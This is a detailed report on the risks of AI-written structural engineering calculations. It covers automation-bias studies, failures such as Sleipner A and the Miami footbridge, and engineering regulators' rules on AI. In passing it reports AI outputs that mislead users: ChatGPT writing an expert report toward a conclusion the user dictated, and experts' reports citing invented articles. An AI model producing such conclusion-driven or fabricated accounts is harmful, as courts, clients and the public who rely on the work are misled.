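OpenAI's next model, o3, solved both power factor problems essentially correctly. Better models therefore leave fewer errors to find, so their users get less practice at finding them and may also become less careful. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures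 and 21 cents after five.

A reviewer who has approved 50 correct calculations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may check it less closely. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no clear difference. If engineers react in the same way, a model's mistake on a simple beam will not make them especially wary of its more complicated work.

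### Do experts fall for it?

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no expertise in the task and little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies where experts did a task suited to their work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

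The survey suggests that many of the crowd workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. A bonus did not help in Beck's experiment, but it was only 75 pence for the top tenth, far less than an engineer could be liable for if a floor collapsed. The difficulty of the task may also matter. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions they could not verify at the time, whereas an engineer with enough time can verify a bending moment.

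Even experts sometimes follow an AI's wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The study counts the wrong switches as automation bias and reports a rate of about 7% of all assessments.

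That rate understates the danger of a wrong answer from the AI, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among the remaining assessments, where the AI could have spoiled a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make the experts give in to the AI more often, but when they gave in under pressure, their final estimates were further from the truth.

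### Deciding before seeing the answer

The most obvious remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, as the pathologists' study did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did the same when it compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants made an identification, then received advice that could contradict it. The West Point group switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

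These rates are low, but they are not proof that deciding first works, because everyone measured had decided first and there is no figure for similar people who saw the advice straight away. Holding on to a first judgement can also mean rejecting correct advice, as happened here. This does less harm in an engineering office, where a disagreement can lead to a second look at the calculation instead of an immediate choice between two answers.

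Another remedy is to have the AI withhold its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more cases in which something was wrong. A checking tool that flags only high-confidence errors could have a similar effect if engineers assume that unflagged calculations are correct.

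The West Point study counted cases in which people followed wrong advice, but not cases in which they overlooked something because the AI had not mentioned it. The floor beam's missing buckling check is an error of the second kind. An engineer who writes down an estimate of 160 kNm before opening the model's calculation will find that the two agree, and may stop checking. The engineer should also list beforehand the checks that the design code requires for a beam when the floor may not hold its top in place.

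## Case reports of design errors that escaped checking

Evidence of the damage a missed error can do has to come from real cases, because nobody builds from the wrong answers in an experiment. Two of the best documented cases are a North Sea platform that sank in 1991 and a Florida footbridge that collapsed in 2018. Neither involved a language model. In both, the software ran normally and qualified engineers checked the work, but the critical number was wrong by almost half.

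### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A is a gas platform off Norway. Its first base was a hollow concrete structure 110 metres high, made of 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger, to prepare for fitting the deck, when a wall cracked and water rushed into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, reports that all 22 people on board got off unhurt in the 18 minutes or so before it sank. The base broke up on the way down, and the total loss was about $700 million.

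The wall was part of a tricell, a small triangular gap between neighbouring cells. The tricells were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down, so their walls had to withstand the water pressure. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that a base whose walls are too thick will not float or will not be stable under tow. Designers of such structures therefore accept rather low safety factors, and here they specified outer walls of 490 mm instead of 500 mm.

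The error was in the shear force at the ends of the tricell walls, which tends to slice through a wall where it meets its neighbours. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which advised the inquiry set up by the platform's owner, Statoil, traced the error to the finite-element analysis. The analysis had underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, so the true value was almost 1.9 times the calculated one.

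The calculated strength was wrong as well. Compression along a wall helps it resist shear, and the design method, taken from Norway's 1977 concrete code, overestimated this effect. It gave the wall a capacity of 120 metres of water head, above the required 105 metres (70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5). The wall failed at about 65 metres.

The reinforcement left little safety margin. Stirrups, the steel links that resist shear by tying the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below where the wall failed, and a bar across the corner of the tricell was too short. Collins and colleagues, whom the design firm had hired to study the failure, calculated that either continuing the stirrups upwards or lengthening the bar by half a metre would have allowed the wall to withstand about 20 metres more head. The base would then have survived the fitting of the deck, though with a factor of about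 1.2 instead of 1.5.

The designers' software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high, the software did not select the ends of the tricell walls. The formal quality assurance, which Collins and colleagues call expensive, also missed the error. The engineers' hand checks may have been sound, but they covered only places selected using the faulty analysis. A design office would recreate this arrangement if it let a language model both write a calculation and choose which lines to review.

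A short hand calculation could have exposed the error. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for users of finite-element programs, points out that an engineer can often predict where the worst sections will be and, for the tricell, the size of the shear too. At a head of 70 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 700 kN/m². A wall under uniform pressure, supported the same way at both ends, transfers half its load to each end, whatever its stiffness. The shear at each end is therefore about 350 kN per metre of height for every metre of the wall's clear width. An analysis that gives little more than half that shear needs to be explained before construction begins.

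The causes are well established. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) records that the builder's own inquiry reached the same main conclusion, and that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it. The later analysis for the design firm predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the actual 65, but the analysts already knew the actual figure.

Correcting the computer analysis would take a long time, and the idle gas field was losing perhaps $1 million a day. The engineers therefore designed the replacement by hand, with the slide-rule methods used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. When the new computer results arrived, the design was complete and most of the structure was standing. Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, argued that teaching should put more weight on basic structural mechanics and that commercial software should warn users of likely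 errors.

### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a concrete footbridge under construction in Miami fell onto a road open to traffic. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The span was 53 metres long and weighed about 930 US tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019), a report by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency.

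The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), which places the start of the failure at the north end, where the last diagonal of the truss met the deck. This diagonal, member 11, sloped at about 32 degrees. The horizontal part of its force pushed it toward the end of the deck, while the vertical part pressed it down, creating friction that helped hold it in place. The builders had cast the diagonal onto concrete that had already hardened, which made the joint a likely place for it to slide.

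With the values that the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, chose, the American bridge code gives the resistance to sliding as

V = 0.9 × (S + P)

where S is the force that the steel bars crossing the joint can supply and P the permanent force pressing the joint together. The NTSB gives forces in kips, or thousands of pounds, each about 4.45 kN. The bars supplied 288 kips and FIGG took P as 1,233, so the resistance came to 0.9 × 1,521 = 1,369 kips. The sliding force in FIGG's calculation was 978 kips, and the joint passed.

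After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each built a separate model of the bridge, all in different software. Their results for this joint agreed to within about 2%:

| | FIGG's design | Federal check |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding force (demand) | 978 kips | 1,806 to 1,846 kips |
| Resistance (capacity) | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Demand as a share of capacity | 71% | 160% to 163% |

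FIGG's calculated resistance was too high because the firm applied a safety factor in the wrong direction. Designers normally multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 to be cautious, but at this joint the weight also pressed the surfaces together, so overstating it made the joint look stronger. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who are not always there, as part of the permanent force. The units and arithmetic were correct. The code also caps the resistance according to the joint's area. With the values the NTSB lists, the cap is 1,191 kips, which FIGG's figure apparently exceeded.

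The error in the sliding force was more serious, because correcting it alone would have made the joint fail the check, even with the inflated resistance. The joint would still have passed with the correct resistance and FIGG's sliding force of 978 kips.

FIGG already had a much better figure for this joint, 1,990 kips, from its model of the finished bridge. This was one of four computer models it had built of the bridge at various stages. The 978 kips came from another model of nearly the same condition, which should have given a similar result. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG used the lower number. The main span first had to carry its own weight before the tower and second span were in place. Both would have helped to resist the push in the finished bridge, which may have seemed a reason to disregard the higher figure.

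The two numbers in the calculation also contradicted each other, and a pocket calculator is enough to show it. FIGG took the pressing force of 1,233 kips from the model of the finished bridge and the sliding force of 978 from the other. Both are parts of a single force in a single diagonal, so the slope fixes the ratio between them. At 31.8 degrees, the horizontal part is 1.61 times the vertical part:

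1,233 / tan 31.8° = about 1,990 kips

If the diagonal pressed down with 1,233 kips, it also pushed sideways with 1,990 kips, far more than the joint could resist by FIGG's own calculation. This was harder to find than to calculate, because the figure of 978 was on page 1,283 of a calculation at least 1,398 pages long.

### The reviewer who did not check the joint

Other engineers at FIGG had checked the calculations. Florida also required an independent firm to review the design using a different program. Under the state's manual, the firm had to verify the design itself, not just review the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to give the job to another of its own offices. When the state's transport department insisted on an outside firm, FIGG turned to the engineering company Louis Berger, which first quoted $110,000. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed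 to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

Louis Berger built its own finite-element model, but only of the finished bridge. It calculated the forces in the members and did not check the joints between them or the stages of construction. Its engineer told investigators that the original suggestion had included analysing the joints, but that the budget and time did not allow it. The firm nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans met the requirements. Its model covered the force in member 11, so the firm could presumably have calculated the sliding force with one more multiplication.

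The firm was not qualified for this class of work either. The transport department had turned down its application in 2013, but the department's website wrongly listed it as approved, and nobody looked up the original decision.

British rules for highway structures would also require a check team from a separate organisation for a post-tensioned concrete span of this length. A separate organisation did review the Miami bridge, but it did not check the part of the structure that later failed. Florida's manual did not specifically require a check of every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse, which supports giving any second checker, human or AI, a list of what to check.

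On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack from the joint and found that it had opened. By 13 March the cracks had grown considerably, and the contractor pressed FIGG for advice. FIGG replied that the cracks were not a safety issue and recommended tightening steel rods inside member 11 again. Because of the member's slope, the rods pushed the joint sideways 1.6 times as hard as they pressed it together. The bridge collapsed during this work, which no outside engineer had reviewed. In Yang and Wang's tests, several models disregarded a gauge reading that contradicted the mechanics they expected, and FIGG's engineers went ahead despite much stronger evidence than a gauge reading.

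The NTSB's summary, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, gives the errors in load and capacity as the probable cause and the inadequate review as a contributing one. According to Equipment World's *NTSB*, FIGG instead blames the contractor for not roughening the hardened concrete before casting the diagonal, and cites tests by its consultant. The NTSB agreed that the surface was too smooth, but noted that FIGG's drawings for this joint did not specify roughening. It also concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface. The federal figures support this, because the 1,130 kips is already based on a rough surface.

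### Two reports to CROSS

Most design errors never get a public inquiry. CROSS, a confidential British scheme, collects some of these through voluntary reports from engineers, which it publishes anonymously with expert comments. In *What we're learning from CROSS*, Livesey (2025), who runs the scheme's operations, counts more than 1,000 published reports in 20 years.

In one case, a concrete floor slab in a large house had to carry a concrete block wall, and everything resting on that wall, with no wall directly below. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* explains that the designer entered the blockwork in a three-dimensional model as if it were a concrete wall, then transferred the slab to a second program to work out its reinforcement. The transfer turned the wall into a beam as deep as the wall was high. For the same width and material, bending stiffness grows with the cube of the depth,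 so a wall 2.5 metres high would be 1,000 times as stiff as a slab 250 mm thick. The program therefore treated the wall as spanning the gap by itself, and the slab appeared to carry little load. Real blockwork cannot span like that because it cracks under tension.

The builders put in less than half the reinforcement the slab needed. The error was found when the wall above cracked badly, just before workers were due to lay 75 mm of screed on the slab. Workers propped the slab and later installed a heavy steel beam underneath, which meant taking down ceilings and diverting pipes and cables.

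In this case, hardly anyone had checked the design. The missing checks Livesey lists include basic hand calculations, an independent review of the model and a review of the final drawings by someone experienced. Estimating the bending moment with the wall treated simply as a load on the slab would have shown that the slab had about half the steel it needed. The experts also suggest looking at the stresses in the modelled wall, which were impossible for blockwork and would have taken moments to spot.

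Careless modelling of walls has occurred more than once. CROSS's account of the slab appeared again in 2024 as *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues*, and Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes a later case. The engineer who reported the later case advises designers who are unsure of the software to enter masonry walls only as loads, which is inconvenient but tends to be safe. An AI agent that prepares input for a solver must also decide whether to enter walls only as loads.

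The steel section with wrong properties in a program's database, mentioned earlier, is a simpler case. CROSS, which published it in April 2026, recommends varied methods of quality assurance. Comparing the entry with a printed table would catch the error, as would a rough calculation from the beam's dimensions. The floor beam from the worked example has flanges 142.2 mm wide and 11.2 mm thick, and a web 6.8 mm thick. Treating the section as three rectangles gives a second moment of area of about 15,370 cm⁴. This is between 2% and 3% below the two published values because the rectangles leave out the rounded corners, but it is close enough to reveal a 10% error in a database.

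Agents make this check easier to skip. An engineer who opens the section table at least sees the numbers, but an agent can request a "406x140x46" from the program by name without displaying them. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) covers a related risk, that old programs may give incorrect and possibly unsafe results.

### AI-written engineering work in the record

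A limited search found no structural failure traced to an AI-written calculation. It also found no licensing board case, building project or CROSS report in which such a calculation or an AI-written code clause had caused problems. Such cases may well exist. The search did find cases involving expert reports in court.

The most serious case concerns a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, that killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Gas had leaked from a poorly made hose, and plaintiffs suing 3M say the company had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. Martínez (2026) reports in *3M's Disputed Role In Factory Explosion Heard By Texas Jury* that 3M blamed the factory's carelessness. According to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, an expert witness for 3M used ChatGPT to write significant portions of a report on whether the company had met its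 standard of care. The article's title comes from the expert's instructions to ChatGPT.

This report concerned liability, not a design calculation, and its main fault was that the expert had asked for a conclusion instead of an analysis. Checking the arithmetic would not have corrected that. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, lists the case. As of August 2026, it was the only entry found there that named engineers among the AI's users.

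A lawsuit over an axe whose head came loose and injured its owner's face comes closer to design. The owner's expert proposed that the manufacturer should have secured the head with a pin through the head and handle. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* recounts that the expert asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure such a head after finishing the report, and that the manufacturer sought to exclude the testimony for this reason. The court allowed it in April 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the expert had used ChatGPT only to confirm a conclusion already reached. The expert was right to ask afterwards, but the confirmation was weak evidence for the design, because a pin is a common way to fix a tool head and a model would probably suggest it whether or not it suited this axe.

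Outside engineering, courts have caught experts whose reports cite articles that do not exist. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes an expert whom a court in Tacoma excluded in August 2026. Opposing lawyers find these errors because they have good reason to look up each reference, and an invented article is easy to expose. A misapplied deflection formula in the calculation for a house extension is harder to spot, and there is no opposing lawyer to look for it.

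The lack of known structural failures is therefore weak evidence that AI calculations are safe. FIGG dated its final calculations February 2017, and the bridge fell 13 months later. The NTSB adopted its findings in October 2019. The error came to light quickly because the joint was so overloaded that it failed under little more than the bridge's own weight. A beam that is too weak only when a full crowd is on it may stand for decades before anyone notices.

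These cases also cannot show how often checking fails. CROSS's 1,000 reports amount to about 50 a year, but nobody knows how many designs engineers produced in that time or how many errors they did not report. Mistakes that a colleague catches quickly are rarely reported, which makes checking look worse than it is. Investigators also know where the structure broke, while a checker reviewing 1,398 pages does not. The cases are good evidence of how an error passes through several checks and of its consequences, but error rates have to come from tests such as those on human and AI checkers.

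Tracing a failure to an AI model would also require a record that someone had used one. In Miami, investigators could trace the figures 978 and 1,233 to particular computer models because the calculation listed its sources. In the 3M case, the expert had made public the instructions given to ChatGPT. An engineer who copies an AI model's figures into the office's standard template leaves no such record unless a client or professional body requires one. If that calculation later proves wrong, investigators will probably attribute the error to the engineer's misreading of a drawing.

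## What professional bodies and regulators require

Most of what professional bodies have published about AI is advice. The binding rules are generally older, do not mention language models, and cover who may sign a design and who must check it. A disciplinary committee can still use the advice to judge whether an engineer worked competently.

### The Institution of Structural Engineers

The Institution of Structural Engineers, a professional body based in London, gives unusually detailed advice on calculations, though none of it is binding in itself. The advice starts with treating a model as an inexperienced junior engineer, who will get some answers wrong. The Institution adds that a model, unlike a good junior, is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help.

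The engineer should tell the model the structure's country, type and material, and then ask for one piece of the design at a time, such as the bending resistance of a beam. The reply should give clause and equation numbers and define every quantity. Because models sometimes invent equations, the engineer should confirm that each one is in the design code. Working in small pieces makes each answer easier to check, but the engineer has to know which pieces the design needs. For the floor beam, the model might calculate lateral-torsional buckling only if the engineer asked for it.

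The most outdated advice is to leave the calculating to people. It dates from June 2025 and relies on GPT-4's answer about its own reliability. Newer models that run code make few arithmetic errors. Their remaining errors mostly concern loads, supports and missing checks, which a person who only does the arithmetic will not find. An office can reasonably let software do the arithmetic, as long as someone works out from the drawings what it should calculate.

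The Institution wants engineers to check a model's calculation as they would a graduate's, by knowing how the calculation should be done and confirming that it was done that way. This comparison overstates the model's reliability, because a graduate's competence is stable from one day to the next, whereas Opus 5 rejected far fewer impossible problems when researchers retested it about a day later.

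The Institution states that models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers". For the simpler structures in categories 0 and 1 of the UK highways scheme, designers may use a model to look for omissions and inconsistencies in their own work. A competent chartered engineer must then check the work and accept responsibility for it. For categories 2 and 3, which need a separate check team, the designer should give the checker a record of which model they used. The checker should not use the same model or any tool built on it.

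The last point matters because many firms' own AI tools are wrappers that pass the user's question to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Two firms could each believe they had an independent tool while both used the same model. The rule is sensible, but models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so switching companies alone gives a checker less independence than the rule implies. The record should include the date and the full reply as well as the model's name, because Opus 5's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same.

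The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that firms have a senior engineer review any design AI produces and always tell the client what they use AI for. It also suggests keeping these tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. Staff should have a way to report concerns, possibly anonymously, and the firm should be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects it may have affected, which requires a record of which projects used it.

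### Responsible charge in the United States

US states license engineers, and an engineer who signs or seals a design must have been in responsible charge of it. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), takes this to mean active involvement from conception to completion, and says that reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough. Read strictly, this rules out using a model to produce a complete design from a brief and then having an engineer review and seal it, however thorough the review, because the design decisions would already have been made.

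NSPE is a voluntary society, but state law also uses the concept of responsible charge. North Carolina's administrative code forbids licensees to seal a document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. The state's licensing board applies this binding rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Licensees must control the data that goes into the model, keep detailed records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. An engineer could reproduce the floor beam calculation with a calculator and a table of steel sections, but would presumably need a conventional solver for a whole building.

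A licensee could meet this condition by being able to reproduce the result, without anyone having recomputed the design. The condition does exclude users who could not have done the work themselves. Such users are a danger, as shown by the unsafe house-extension beams that a British local authority's engineer finds every week.

The state boards also have a common statement on AI, which their national council, NCEES, adopted in 2025. Under it, licensees should check AI output independently before using it, document methods, data sources and assumptions, and not use AI to practise outside their competence. Idaho's board sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 with the letter *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which explains that the statement is not part of Idaho law or rules. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) has a policy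 that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement.

NSPE's ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies these principles to a case. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had lost the mentor who used to review drafts. Engineer A used AI to draft both a report on a contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, then checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

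The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) judged that an engineer who used an AI drafting tool acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the work and giving it to the client. The board did not object to the tool itself, but said that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It was less clear about disclosure. The board argued in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but concluded that engineers have no duty to do so unless the contract requires it.

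In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, calls the American rules on AI a patchwork and expects inconsistent guidance until the rules settle. Cornett suggests that an investigator handling a complaint should ask whether AI was the right tool, used in the right way and under proper oversight, not merely whether the engineer used it.

### Canada and Australia

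Canadian regulators give more detailed guidance on checks. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, builds on British Columbia's existing procedure for design software. Under that procedure, engineers should periodically run the software on a textbook problem or a past job, and record who ran the test, when, and what they had to correct. For AI, they may also need to note the make and version, try a range of test cases, and record the inputs and outputs. Engineers must keep project records for at least ten years after the project ends.

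The advisory distinguishes static AI, which returns the same output for the same input, from dynamic AI, which changes over time and may need validating at every use. Commercial language models fit neither description well. They may not learn from each use, but their answers vary between runs and the provider can change the model at any time, so an office would be safer treating them as dynamic.

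APEGA, Alberta's engineering regulator, tells engineers in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) to treat AI results like those of software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. In Engineers Australia's *Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), some members likened greater use of AI to the introduction of the calculator. But someone needs to rework a model's choice of loads, unlike a calculator's multiplication. APEGA's more useful rule is that engineers who cannot judge the validity of AI results should not use AI in their practice.

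PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, is the most demanding of these documents. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers, examine how it responds to changed inputs, and keep records that an auditor could follow. They must also verify AI output independently, using "traditional methods or professional judgment". The word "or" weakens this requirement, because an engineer relying on judgment alone could find the floor beam's deflection of 3.2 mm plausible and miss the wrong formula.

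In British Columbia, the regulator's bylaws also require an engineer who was not involved in a structural design to review it before the documents are issued for construction. This applies whether or not AI was used, unless the regulator has exempted that class of structure. Before the review, the engineer responsible for the design writes a risk assessment, which determines whether the reviewer may come from the same firm.

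Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of Structural Designs* (2023) defines this review as a qualitative examination of a substantially complete design, which is less than independent recomputation. The review might well miss a wrong figure such as the Miami bridge's sliding force. Documented checks of the calculations are a separate duty.

In Australia, no registration board appears to have issued a rule specific to AI. Under Queensland's general law, someone who is not a registered engineer may carry out professional engineering services only under the direct supervision of one who is, except for work done to a prescriptive standard. Mondaq's *Board takes regulatory action against engineers in Queensland* lists the supervisor's duties as directing, overseeing and evaluating the work and taking full responsibility for it. Breaches can lead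 to prosecution, and according to *Direct supervision elements and responsibilities*, from the state's engineering board, BPEQ, someone without detailed records may be unable to prove that an engineer supervised them. An unregistered person who gets a design from a chatbot would presumably need the same supervision as one who works it out by hand.

The documents differ most on whether to tell the client:

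| Body | Status of the document | Telling the client about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institution of Structural Engineers | Advice | Always |
| NSPE | Ethics opinion | No general duty, but preferable |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Advice on meeting binding bylaws | No explicit duty, but consider sharing the risks |
| PEGNL | Guideline; ignoring it could lead to discipline | Required if AI materially influences the work |

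### Nuclear plants and railways

Nuclear rules separated designer and checker long before language models existed. *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, which is binding on US nuclear plants, requires a check that each design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a test programme. People other than the original designers must do the check, but they may belong to the same organisation, which makes the rule looser than the British one for category 3 bridges. The US rule refers to "individuals or groups", which makes it hard to count a model as the checker.

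The US Department of Energy standard *Configuration Management* (2003) lists what the second person must confirm when someone changes a design, including whether the inputs and constraints are correctly identified and whether the calculations are complete and correct. For the floor beam, that would cover both the wrong building use and the missing buckling check.

These rules may change. In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting plant owners choose a new, internationally aligned quality assurance standard. The Department of Energy (DOE) has also tried AI on licensing documents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. A document can read well even if it confuses the two.

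The railway industry offers a more concrete model for handling AI-written work. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a project at the French company CLEARSY to check the track data that the European Train Control System relies on, such as the positions of balises, which are transponders between the rails. Anthropic's Claude drafted rules in a mathematical language, including one that two balises in the same group must be at least 5 metres apart. A solver then tests the data against the rules.

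CLEARSY assigns a reviewer, by role, to each of eight kinds of output, along with a reference to compare it with and grounds for rejecting it. These are four of them:

| Output | Reviewer | Reference | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| List linking each clause to a rule | Signalling engineer and mathematics reviewer | Railway specification | A rule misses or misreads its clause, or goes beyond it |
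| Draft rule | Mathematics reviewer | The clause and a style guide | The rule is too strict or too loose, or its units don't match |
| Test scenario written by the model | Signalling engineer | The train simulator | The simulator refuses it, or the run looks wrong |
| Violation found by the solver | Mathematics reviewer and signalling engineer | The rule and its clause | The fault is in the rule, not the data |

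Some early distance rules failed because they did not allow for the solver storing 5 metres as 500 units. The solver's reports are worth copying because they list rules that found nothing to check separately from rules that passed. When CLEARSY applied 42 rules to a dataset with planted faults, 28 passed, 7 found violations and 7 had nothing to check. A beam-checking program could likewise print "buckling: not checked" instead of omitting the check and reporting a pass.

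In Lecomte and Germain's main example of the arrangement stopping an AI error, the simulator rejected a scenario Claude had written that looked valid. The example is weaker than it first appears, because the simulator rejected the scenario for lacking two required digital fingerprints, not because it detected a dangerous track layout. The rules also cover only part of the specification. Of 147 rules in the catalogue, the system could test 43, and the team had written 22. Review was still under way, and the researchers had not yet reported how often reviewers rejected Claude's work or how long reviewing took.

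### A workflow from low to high consequence

Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) proposes matching the checks to the harm an error could cause. Reworded text needs only a basic review. A competent engineer should review preliminary analysis against known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences a design decision, a safety-critical part or a formal sign-off needs verification, traceable sources and independent review. The advice is not binding and leaves out much of the detail.

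Combining these levels with the other rules and the evidence on checkers gives the following workflow. No single body prescribes it:

| Use of the model | What the office records | Who recomputes what | What the checker sees first | Outside organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a report | Usually nothing | Nobody, but the author reads the result | The new text beside the old | No |
| Trial sizes for an early design | Model, version, date, request and reply | The engineer estimates the main results | The brief | No |
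| An ordinary beam that someone will build | Also the source of every input, the edition of the code and the results of each check | Software repeats the sums; a second engineer recomputes the main demands and capacities | The brief and drawings, then a list of required checks, then the calculation | Only if local rules or the risk assessment require it |
| A long-span bridge or similarly complex structure | Also every model used on either side | A check team analyses the structure again, without the designer's model | The requirements and drawings, but not the designer's calculation sheets | Yes |

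The guidance on AI hardly addresses the order in which a checker should see the material, so advice on this comes mainly from research on people. Under British rules, the checker of a bridge in the highest category already works without seeing the designer's calculation sheets.

An office could also borrow CLEARSY's idea of deciding in advance the grounds for returning a calculation. For the floor beam, these might be an input that nobody can trace to a drawing or the brief, a listed clause with no matching line in the calculation, or a difference of more than 2% from the checker's bending moment. A smaller tolerance would produce needless disputes, since two correct section tables differ by 1%. The engineer would have to explain a difference above 2% before either figure could go into the design.

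The model needs checking as well as the calculation. An office following PEGNL and Engineers and Geoscientists BC would keep a set of problems with known answers and test a model on them before approving it, then again at intervals. Some of the problems should be impossible, because a test using only sound ones could miss a decline in the model's ability to reject impossible ones. Opus 5's ability to solve sound problems barely changed when its rejection rate for impossible ones fell.

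### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Good measurements of how much effort AI saves in engineering work are lacking. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), from the US National Reactor Innovation Center, reports that experts judged an AI-written chapter of a nuclear safety document to be an acceptable first draft. The center expects such drafts to cut the effort of producing documents by about 50%. This is a forecast for documents that are mostly text, and the savings on a design calculation could be very different.

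Whether AI saves time depends on how much extra checking the signing engineer has to do. Suppose a calculation takes 10 hours to write and a second engineer needs 4 hours to check it, for a total of 14. If a model halves the writing time, the total falls to 9 hours. The 4-hour check was necessary anyway, so it should not be counted as extra time due to AI. But the engineer who signs has lost the chance to notice slips while doing the work and needs some extra time to make up for it. If recomputing the main demands and capacities takes 2 hours, the total is 11 and the office still saves 3. If the engineer reworks everything and needs 8 hours, the total is 17, which is 3 hours more than without AI.

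In the 11-hour version, checking takes 6 hours, more than half the total, compared with less than a third before. A manager looking for savings will notice this. Saving on checking can leave parts of a design unreviewed, as on the Miami bridge, where the outside reviewer cut its price sharply and did not check the joints. Firms that quote lower fees because a model writes their calculations should therefore agree on the time for checking before they set the price.

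Software can reduce the time a check takes without weakening it. Repeating sums, tracking units and comparing section properties with a table take almost no human time. Having another model review the work also takes little effort, but someone has to read its comments, and there can be hundreds.

### Who is liable

The professional bodies agree that an engineer who uses AI remains responsible for the work. Engineers Europe states that AI does not transfer liability, and PEGNL will not accept software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. PEGNL can take disciplinary action against an engineer who ignored its guideline, but only the courts can decide who is legally liable for any harm.

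Little seems settled about how courts would divide liability for AI-influenced work among the engineer, the firm and the model's supplier. Engineers and Geoscientists BC lists civil liability among the uncertain risks, and PEGNL recommends that contracts clarify it. NSPE, a professional society, argues that people who design, develop or deploy AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Until lawmakers adopt something like that proposal, an engineer should not count on sharing liability with a software company.

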